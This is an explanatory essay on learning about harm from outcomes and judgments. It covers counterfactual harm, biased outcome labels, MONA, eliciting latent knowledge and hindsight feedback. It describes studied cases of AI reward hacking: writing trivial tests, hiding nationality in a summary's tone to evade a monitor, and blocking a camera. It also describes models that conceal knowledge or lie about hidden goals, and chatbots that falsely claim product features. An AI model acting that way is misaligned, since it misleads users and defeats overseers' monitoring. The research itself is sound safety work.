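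At 19.3 milligrams, the model's formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. The harm is so small because only about four patients in a thousand would do worse than without the drug. Near that dose, a little more improvement came with a large proportional increase in harm. Giving up 0.2 percent of the expected improvement would avoid half of the expected harm, and giving up 2 percent would avoid 90 percent of it. These figures leave out side effects because the utility covers only symptoms.

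### What a learner cannot get from outcomes alone

Most machine learning systems maximize what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective. It depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome that followed, not on what would have followed from another action. Examples include counts of illness and ratings that depend only on what happened.

Their central theorem concerns needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, the way actions produce outcomes could change so that a learner maximizing the objective takes a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others whose possible utilities overlap, so that no action always turns out better than another.

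A learner that sees only treatments and survival can't always tell which treatment is harmful. Imagine a hospital where treatment 1 is harmless and treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it, and a second hospital where the reverse is true. Eighty percent of patients survive under either treatment in both hospitals, so the learner gets the same data from each. A developer could tell it to avoid treatment 2, which would work in the first hospital. In the second, the same rule would make it choose the treatment that, in every hundred patients, kills ten who would otherwise have lived.

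The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not how likely it is. It also gives no reason to prefer judgments to outcomes, because a reward model trained on human ratings is a factual objective too. Richens and colleagues prove that maximizing U − λh never leads to a needlessly harmful action if λ is above zero, but this assumes that the learner can calculate h. In the two hospitals, the learner could not calculate h from survival records, however good it was at causal reasoning.

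Avoiding risk is a poor substitute for avoiding harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number from 0 to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, even though it can only help her. This assistant is penalized for the market's fluctuations, which the trade does not change, so it shrinks or cancels her investment instead. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

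### Disputes over the measure and the default

Some statisticians reject the extra weight on harm. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy that follows the counterfactual approach will generally let more people die. Suppose a third treatment for the disease saves 45 of the 50 patients who would have died and kills 10 of the 50 who would have lived. Fifteen of the 100 patients die under it, compared with 20 under treatment 1. With λ set to 1, each death that the treatment causes counts twice, so the third treatment scores 45 − 20 = 25 and treatment 1 scores 30. The harm-averse doctor therefore chooses treatment 1, even though five more patients die under it.

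Statisticians also disagree about whether detecting harm requires counterfactual reasoning. Mueller and Pearl argued that it does, using an example of a harmful treatment that they said comparing treatments' average results would miss. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that Mueller and Pearl gave the counterfactual analysis data that they withheld from the comparison of averages. It shows that when both analyses use the same data under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, they always reach the same conclusion about whether there is harm. The verdict that treatment 2 kills patients came from an assumed causal model, not from trial data, so it need not conflict with this result.

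*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) argues that rankings of treatments by counterfactual harm can be circular when there are more than two options. Suppose three patients would have the following scores on three drugs, where higher is better.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drug C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Giving everyone A instead of B makes one patient worse off, while giving everyone B instead of A makes two worse off. A doctor who counts the people harmed would therefore choose A over B, and by the same count B over C and C over A. This cycle disappears if the doctor measures every drug against one fixed default, such as no drug, because each drug then has a single harm score.

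The doctor still has to choose that default, and the choice can change whether something counts as harm. Bread with birthwort seeds harms a villager compared with clean bread, but it may save her life compared with no food in a famine. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question. They suggest using a placebo as the default when measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when judging whether a doctor was negligent.

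*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about the right level, and they see showing where people disagree as an advantage of their definition.

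One objection to measuring harm against a default action is that the default itself can never count as harmful, since it cannot be worse than itself. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, using the guidelines as the default would mean the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and need not be what the doctor ought to do. Someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug.

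Beckers and colleagues also want to cover cases where something else was about to do the same damage. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, then by a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the heart attack did him no harm. Their definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, in which case he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack.

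Holding facts fixed can also produce odd verdicts. The longer version of *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy then shoots the soldier, but if the officer had swum out, a second enemy would have shot the soldier instead. The soldier would therefore have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the second enemy did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

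For most foods, a developer can avoid these puzzles by comparing a dish with the one the kitchen would otherwise have served. The records don't determine which comparison to use, so outcome supervision relies on human judgment before training starts.

### Choosing what to record

A developer also has to choose an outcome measure. Two American health studies, which share two authors, show how this choice can go well or badly.

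Doctors use X-rays to grade osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. The usual scale for knees comes from decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may not reflect all of the damage.

Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could account for extra pain only if something in the image was correlated with that pain. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. The table shows how much of the difference in pain between groups each measure accounted for.

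| Groups compared | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so its advantage did not come only from detecting patients' race in their X-rays.

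These results could affect who gets surgery, because doctors are more likely to replace knees with worse grades. If severe pain and a severe score were enough to qualify for surgery, using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. Pierson and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

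The patients' reports of pain are outcome measures, whereas the radiologists' grades are judgments. Radiologists still had some influence on the training because, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the researchers also tuned the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

The share of the racial gap that the network accounted for also depended on whose outcomes it was trained on. When the researchers retrained it without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. Even the network trained on the full set of patients explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade. The researchers could not identify which features of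 the knee it used.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for illness. But health systems spend less on Black patients, who have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The paper estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

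The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still made this mistake. Of two equally sick patients, one might live near a hospital and run up bills of $10,000 a year, while the other can't get there and runs up $4,000. A perfect forecast of their costs would rank the first patient as needing more help. In a talk covering both studies, which he co-authored, Mullainathan (2021) first blames the label, because the program did what its developers had asked. He traces the deeper problem to the habit of using "utilization" (how much care people receive) and "health" as synonyms.

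Error in an outcome measure can thus behave like the shared bias in people's ratings. If low spending makes a group look healthier than it is, a model trained on more billing records will only learn that pattern more precisely. Pain was a better measure of knee damage than cost was of illness, but it would be a bad measure of the harm from the Danube bread, since birthwort destroys kidneys for years without causing pain.

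### Harms missing from the records

Even a good outcome measure provides no data on options that nobody has tried. Suppose the invented village starts recording meals. The villagers never eat the 12 foods they condemn, so those foods have no records. Each of the other 88 foods has 20 recorded meals. As before, illness follows 30 percent of meals of a toxic food and 5 percent of meals of a safe one.

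On average, a toxic food has six illnesses in its 20 meals and a safe food has one, but chance will make some toxic foods look safe and some safe foods look toxic. The learner needs a cutoff, the number of illnesses at which it flags a food as toxic.

| Illnesses needed for a flag | Unrecognized toxins found, out of 3 | Safe foods flagged, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 4 or more | 2.7 | 1.4 |
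| 5 or more | 2.3 | 0.2 |

These are averages over many possible sets of records. With a cutoff of four, a toxic food has an 89 percent chance of being flagged and a safe food has a 1.6 percent chance. The learner usually flags all or most of the toxic foods that nobody in the village suspects, along with one or two safe ones.

The outcome learner learns nothing about the seven toxic foods that the villagers condemn. If it treats foods without records as safe, it makes about 8.7 errors, an accuracy of 91 percent. The learner that copies the villagers makes eight. The copier finds seven of the ten toxic foods and wrongly bans five safe ones, while the outcome learner finds 2.7 toxic foods and bans 1.4 safe ones. A school kitchen that used the outcome learner might serve badly prepared cassava, which the villagers condemn.

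More records of the same kind would not help with these seven foods. With records of 100 meals of each of the 88 foods that villagers eat, the learner would make almost no mistakes about those foods, but it would still have no records of the other 12. Someone would have to eat 240 meals to provide 20 records of each condemned food, and about 47 of those meals would cause illness. The villagers would be right to refuse these meals if some of the toxins can kill.

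Even when people eat a toxic food, the records miss harm that has not yet appeared. Suppose one of the three unrecognized toxins acts like birthwort and makes people ill only after decades. The records of its 20 meals would look like those of a safe food, and the average number of toxins found would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. If the developer waited for the illness to appear, children would have eaten the food for years by then. The village might also have changed its crops or cooking, so the records would describe meals that nobody eats any more.

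A learner needs very large records to detect rare harms. Even if none of 20 meals of a food leads to illness, the true rate of illness could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 meals would be absent from about nine out of ten sets of 1,000 meals. This hardly matters if the harm is a mild rash, but if it is a fatal reaction, the learner can correct its estimate only after someone has died.

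### Records that a system can change

The system's own behavior can also affect the records. Suppose the system that runs the school kitchen also writes to parents, and is rewarded when clinic visits are low. It might first tell parents that stomach aches are normal at the start of term, and then serve a cheap toxic dish. Neither step would look very suspicious alone, but together they would make children sick while keeping recorded clinic visits low.

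Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study plans of this kind. They call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and multi-step reward hacking when this takes several actions that work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses each action to maximize

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

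The letter to parents earns credit for the low number of clinic visits that follows. Farquhar and colleagues propose to choose each action to maximize

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model, and the forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, because training optimizes only one step ahead, while the overseer considers later steps. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step seems sensible to the overseer. In the kitchen example, sending the letter would earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

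Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests so easy that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model wrote better code under MONA, although its measured reward was lower.

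In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers made up the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

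The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the task ended when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then collected two rewards. With MONA, it pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended.

The overseer's forecasts did not have to be very accurate, but they had to stay separate from outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

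This is a serious argument for training on judgment, even for a developer who cares only about actual harm. When a system can shape its own records, a forecast made beforehand may be more accurate than the recorded outcome. But the experiments are simplified, and the researchers designed each one so that cheating would be rewarded. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, but not how often that incentive would arise in a real kitchen or hospital.

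MONA does not help against cheating that takes only one action. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. An assistant can likewise flatter its user in one reply. The system can also fool the overseer, since MONA still rewards it for making its next action look good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and combining MONA with other methods of oversight. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

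A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would probably not have found it, because no overseer would have foreseen its value. The same could happen with discoveries about harm. A learner with decades of kidney records might have steered the Danube villagers away from flour with birthwort seeds before anyone knew why it was dangerous. But an overseer who blamed coal would have seen no reason to change the flour, so a system trained with MONA would have earned no approval for suggesting it.

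## Eliciting latent knowledge

An overseer who blamed coal for the Danube kidney disease could still learn the truth from a system trained on kidney records, if he could ask it what it had learned and get an honest answer. The system might have learned to use which flour people ate to predict who would fall ill. Information that a model uses in its predictions but does not report is called latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report this information. Researchers now usually call the problem ELK.

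### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but can't work the machinery, so she builds an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what the camera shows and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

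Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a picture of the diamond while a thief steals the real one, and the owner would like the resulting video. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent in some form that the camera would no longer show the real room, so it contains the information she needs.

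To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator uses only what a person would see, including the predicted video, and works out what that person would conclude.

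| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond | Yes | No |

The owner needs the reporter for cases like the hacked camera. These are also the only cases in the table where the two reporters give different answers, and people who label them from the video will label them incorrectly.

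### Why more labels do not separate the reporters

Suppose people label 10,000 situations and make no mistakes. Both reporters match all 10,000 labels. They would also match another 90,000 correct labels from situations that people understand, so their scores would still be equal.

If the owner adds harder situations, people will label some of them wrongly because the camera misleads them. Training will then favor the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator will match the wrong labels. In the same way, training on villagers' labels favors a learner that copies their mistake about the bread.

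*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both results. It considers learners that earn the highest possible score under any change in circumstances. If the evaluator who scores the answers makes mistakes that a learner can predict, every such learner will give the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a learner that copies the evaluator, unless something in the training favors honest learners over others that score equally well.

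Christiano and colleagues tried to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them and labels the situation himself. An observer who thinks of only three others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies this observer gets the label wrong.

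But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator on the operator's labels, yet it would fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that depends on physics nobody knows.

People could learn the physics, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but a reporter could then simulate these better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that human understanding could keep up with AI systems. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one to explain why a protein folds as it does as well.

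### Why the simulator may be simpler to learn

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, other features of the training, such as a preference for simple solutions, determine which one is learned. A preference for simplicity would not necessarily favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, but its size depends only on how people think about the world. The translator doesn't need that model, but to look up where the diamond is, it has to connect human concepts to the predictor's representation of the world, which may be far more detailed. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

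Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. The direct translator has to contain a list of the exact pattern of cells for each object. If the patterns were ten times as large, this list would be about ten times as long, while the people's rules for how objects behave would grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator would be the simpler program.

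Rewarding speed instead of simplicity might favor the translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, but they describe a case where it could fail. A thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, a reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. Computing whether it is actually safe takes longer, so a reporter trained for speed may learn to answer "yes" without checking.

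The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and how each could fail. One prize-winning idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. He takes a second to put up the screen on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same, but the human simulator's answer changes from "no" to "yes".

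To use this idea, a developer needs a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" into one barely changes its state, but the new sentence describes a very different world.

All these objections are about the worst case. The center rejects a method if someone can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The objections therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. The proof by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule one out, because it doesn't cover training that favors honest learners for reasons other than their scores.

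### A missing observation and a missing theory

The diamond's owner lacks only an observation. If she could walk into the vault, she would see the empty pedestal and know that the diamond was gone. A Danube villager could watch the harvest, grind the flour herself and notice the birthwort seeds in it, and she would still call the bread safe because she doesn't know that the seeds cause the disease.

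Friedl and colleagues give an example of each problem. Astronomers had worked out where Neptune should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle did so with a telescope in 1846. A drone's operator may receive the same laser measurements as the drone's AI but not understand them. An unrecognized toxin is more like the laser measurements, since a better view of the bread would not help.

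A human simulator gives the wrong answer about both the diamond and the bread. A direct translator would tell the owner that the diamond is gone, but its answers about the bread would depend on the question. The table assumes that the predictor has learned that the contaminated flour leads to kidney disease.

| Question about a villager who eats the contaminated bread | Human simulator | Direct translator |
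|---|---|---|
| Are there birthwort seeds in the flour? | Yes | Yes |
| Are her kidneys more likely to fail than if she ate clean bread? | No | Yes |
| Is the bread harmful to her? | No | Yes, if kidney failure is bad for her |
| If her kidneys fail, is dialysis worth leaving her farm for? | Whatever people would say | Unclear |

The villagers know what kidneys are, so the translator can answer the question about kidney failure without explaining aristolochic acid. But it has to translate the predictor's information about both the illness and the ingredients. Christiano and colleagues represent a person's picture of the world as a network of connected facts, which the translator fills in from the predictor's calculations. If it filled in only "the flour contains birthwort seeds" and took the rest from the villager's own beliefs, it would answer that the bread was safe.

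Translation is harder when people's theory refers to something that doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had targeted the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. They consider where to draw the line between such cases a philosophical problem, and would not reject a training method for drawing it in the wrong place.

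If people use "harmful" to refer to actual damage and would accept a correction, as the argument from retraction suggests, the word is easier to translate than "miasma". The translator could tell the villagers that the bread was harming them without having to find something real that matched their theory of safe bread.

An honest answer can be wrong if the predictor has not learned enough. A predictor trained only on videos of meals might never learn anything about kidneys, and a direct translator attached to it would call the bread safe. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty (giving the answer one thinks most likely) from truthfulness (giving the correct answer). They prove that the two coincide for a capable enough learner that is in a position to work out the answer. *Is ELK enough?* argues that having the necessary information may not be sufficient. It claims that with some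 plausible kinds of predictor, even a direct translator would say that the diamond was in the vault no matter where it was.

### Whose interests count

A translator could report every effect of the painter's heart drug and might also predict what she would say about taking it. But the predictor may not represent whether the drug is bad for her overall, because it can predict every video and medical test without determining this. When an action helps some people and hurts others, someone also has to decide whose interests count and how much.

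Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" They want honest answers to plain factual questions, and they propose to use those answers to decide whom to trust with harder ones. For example, a person could compare two possible versions of herself tomorrow, and might prefer to leave decisions to the one who has eaten rather than the one who has missed a meal. That later self would choose a successor in the same way, and after many such steps, someone wiser might judge the long-term results.

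This procedure depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong with their successors. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a slightly altered atmosphere that does no obvious harm but slowly damages people's thinking. Someone comparing today with tomorrow would notice nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could keep people in the conditions they are adapted to, even if it doesn't know why a change would hurt them.

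That is sensible advice about new atmospheres, but it would not have protected the Danube villagers, because the contaminated bread was their ordinary food. The AI would have had to report a danger in something familiar. It could do this if someone asked the factual question of whether the bread increased the risk of kidney failure. The villagers had no reason to ask about bread in particular, so they would have needed to ask which of their habits were making them ill.

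### Training the reporter on outcomes

Outcome records can supply labels that don't depend on what people believed beforehand. Suppose the vault's owner sends inspectors in after each episode and trains the reporter on what they find. In one episode, the video shows the diamond but the inspectors find an empty pedestal. The correct label for "Is the diamond there?" is then "no", but the human simulator's answer is "yes". If the reporter has to match every label, this one case rules out the human simulator. In practice, training reduces the average error, so the owner would need enough of these cases that copying people's mistakes raises the average error significantly.

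The same approach works for the bread. A clinic could record which villagers have kidney damage by age 60. A reporter that copied the villagers' beliefs would fail to predict the damage among people who ate contaminated flour.

However, a third reporter, the outcome-record reporter, also fits these labels. It predicts what the clinic will record, whether or not the record is right. The table shows how the three reporters would answer "Did the bread damage her kidneys?"

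| Villager | Human simulator | Outcome-record reporter | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats clean bread and stays healthy | No | No | No |
| Eats contaminated bread, and the clinic finds the damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eats contaminated bread and dies in an accident at 45, with damage nobody has found | No | No | Yes |

The case of the villager whose kidney damage the clinic finds rules out the human simulator. The case of the villager who dies in the accident would distinguish the other two reporters, but the clinic has no record of her kidney damage. If the developer treats the missing diagnosis as a "no", training penalizes the direct translator for a correct answer. If the developer leaves her case out, training still doesn't distinguish the two reporters.

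The theorems of Friedl and colleagues also apply here, because they don't require the evaluator to be a person. When a clinic's records supply the labels, predictable gaps in the records have the same effect as a judge's predictable mistakes.

Better records would help but would not remove the ambiguity. If the clinic examined the kidneys of everyone who died, the reporter could still learn to predict the examination results. A researcher might hide some diagnoses from the clinic's records and label those cases correctly. These cases would rule out a reporter that predicts the records, but not one that predicts what the researcher knows.

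The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises the same objection to adding sensors to the vault. The owner could install extra cameras or microphones, keep their readings out of the predictor's training, and show them to the people who label the situations. A reporter could still learn to predict those readings and what people would conclude from them.

Experiments after the event have limits too. The owner could have someone build an X-ray machine to check whether the room is really empty, but the AI might have tampered with the machine or its display. In an extreme case the center imagines, tiny machines replace the objects in the room with convincing fakes. If someone broke a fake egg, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. The owner also can't safely rely on an AI to design the experiment, because the experiment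 itself could do the tampering and make it look as if something had been wrong before.

These examples are far-fetched for a village clinic. Birthwort poisoning does not involve tampering with medical records, so a reporter that accurately predicted kidney diagnoses would have given the Danube villagers a very useful warning. Such a reporter would often be almost as good as a direct translator.

The difference matters more when a system uses the reporter's answers to choose its actions, because it may then find actions that make the records look good. In the example of the school kitchen that tells parents to ignore stomach aches, an outcome-record reporter would report that the children will be well, because it predicts few clinic visits. A direct translator would report that the children will be ill at home.

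### Experiments on hidden knowledge

To test elicitation methods, researchers have trained language models to conceal information that the researchers could check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give false answers in specially marked contexts. They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas for extracting information from the numbers a model computes while processing text (its activations). According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

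This suggests that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a false one, but it doesn't show that a probe would work where people don't know the answer. Training a probe on human labels creates the same ambiguity as training the reporter, since the probe may pick up what people would accept as true rather than what is true. Some researchers have found truth-related patterns in activations without using labels, but someone still has to decide whether a pattern represents the truth or a widely held belief.

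Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a particular word without ever saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. Methods that examined the model's internal calculations and methods that used only its text both revealed the word. The same group trained three kinds of models to use knowledge that they denied having (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess the secret. Many of the techniques for eliciting the secret helped the auditor more than simple baselines did, and the most effective ones did not need access to the model's internal calculations.

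Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested ways of making models more honest. Their test models included one that pursued a harmful hidden goal and lied about it, and another that answered mathematics questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. The best methods they tried trained the models to be honest in general, using material unrelated to the tests. This is encouraging because a developer facing an unrecognized toxin would also have to rely on honesty learned from other questions.

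*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using a separate program to read its activations. *MechELK* (2026) searches for internal features that carry knowledge, checks that they affect the model's behavior, and then uses them to elicit that knowledge. It reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure needs independent confirmation, and it would mean little if the method also often reported knowledge that the model did not have.

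*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get better answers from a model than the people who supply the labels could give. It trains the model under several levels of oversight and tells it which level applies. In use, the developer asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model has learned how answers should change as oversight improves and can extend that pattern to the ideal case. But if every evaluator in training believed that the bread was safe, the model might infer that an ideal evaluator would believe it more confidently.

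As of late 2026, these experiments offer useful ways to recover knowledge that researchers can verify, but they do not solve ELK. Friedl and colleagues call for more tests on models with hidden knowledge and for studies of whether honesty on easy questions extends to hard ones. One such study could train a model only on medical writing from before 1993 and ask it what caused the Danube kidney disease. The training data would include Ivić's rabbit experiment, along with many more papers that proposed other causes. Researchers would first have to establish that the model had inferred the link to birthwort, because otherwise "coal" might be an honest answer.

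## Asking for judgments once the consequences are known

Eliciting latent knowledge is hard partly because the people who label a model's answers don't know what the model has learned about the consequences. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by asking for ratings after the consequences are known, for example by asking a villager to rate a dish after she has eaten it. Hindsight feedback is a rating that a judge gives after seeing what followed, in reality or in a simulation. It is still a human judgment, but it depends less on the judge's ability to predict. Liang and colleagues based a training method on hindsight feedback, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

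### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the difference between early and late ratings with two quantities:

- foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)
- hindsight value = Σ p(s) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and z is the person's state of mind after talking to the assistant. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. The foresight value weights each state by b(s | z), how likely she thinks it is after the conversation. The hindsight value weights each state by p(s), how likely it is according to a world model, which predicts what happens in the world.

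Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. Buying it gains her 1 if it has 8K and loses her 1 if it doesn't. The world model gives a 10 percent chance that it has 8K. If the chatbot assures her that it does, she becomes 95 percent sure and buys it.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
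| It has 8K | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |
| It probably doesn't | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training rewards the lie if it uses foresight value and the honest answer if it uses hindsight value. The chatbot's words affect the hindsight value only by changing what she buys. They cannot change the world model's 10 percent if the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

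### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in an invented shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature and can choose one of three options or buy nothing. The chatbot sees a table of each option's price and eight features, while the customer has to ask about the features. The researchers scored each decision by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
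- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

For example, if two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of people. It played the customer, simulated the result of each purchase and judged which of two stores gave better service. Under RLHF it judged right after the conversations, while under RLHS it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement. The chatbots being trained were much smaller, with seven and eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with Llama's 70 billion.

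In one set of simulated tests, the smaller chatbot received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 when trained with RLHF, but its true utility was −0.71. When trained with RLHS, it received a lower rating, 0.41, but had a higher true utility, 0.18. Chatbots trained with RLHF falsely claimed that products had certain features, and customers were satisfied until the products arrived.

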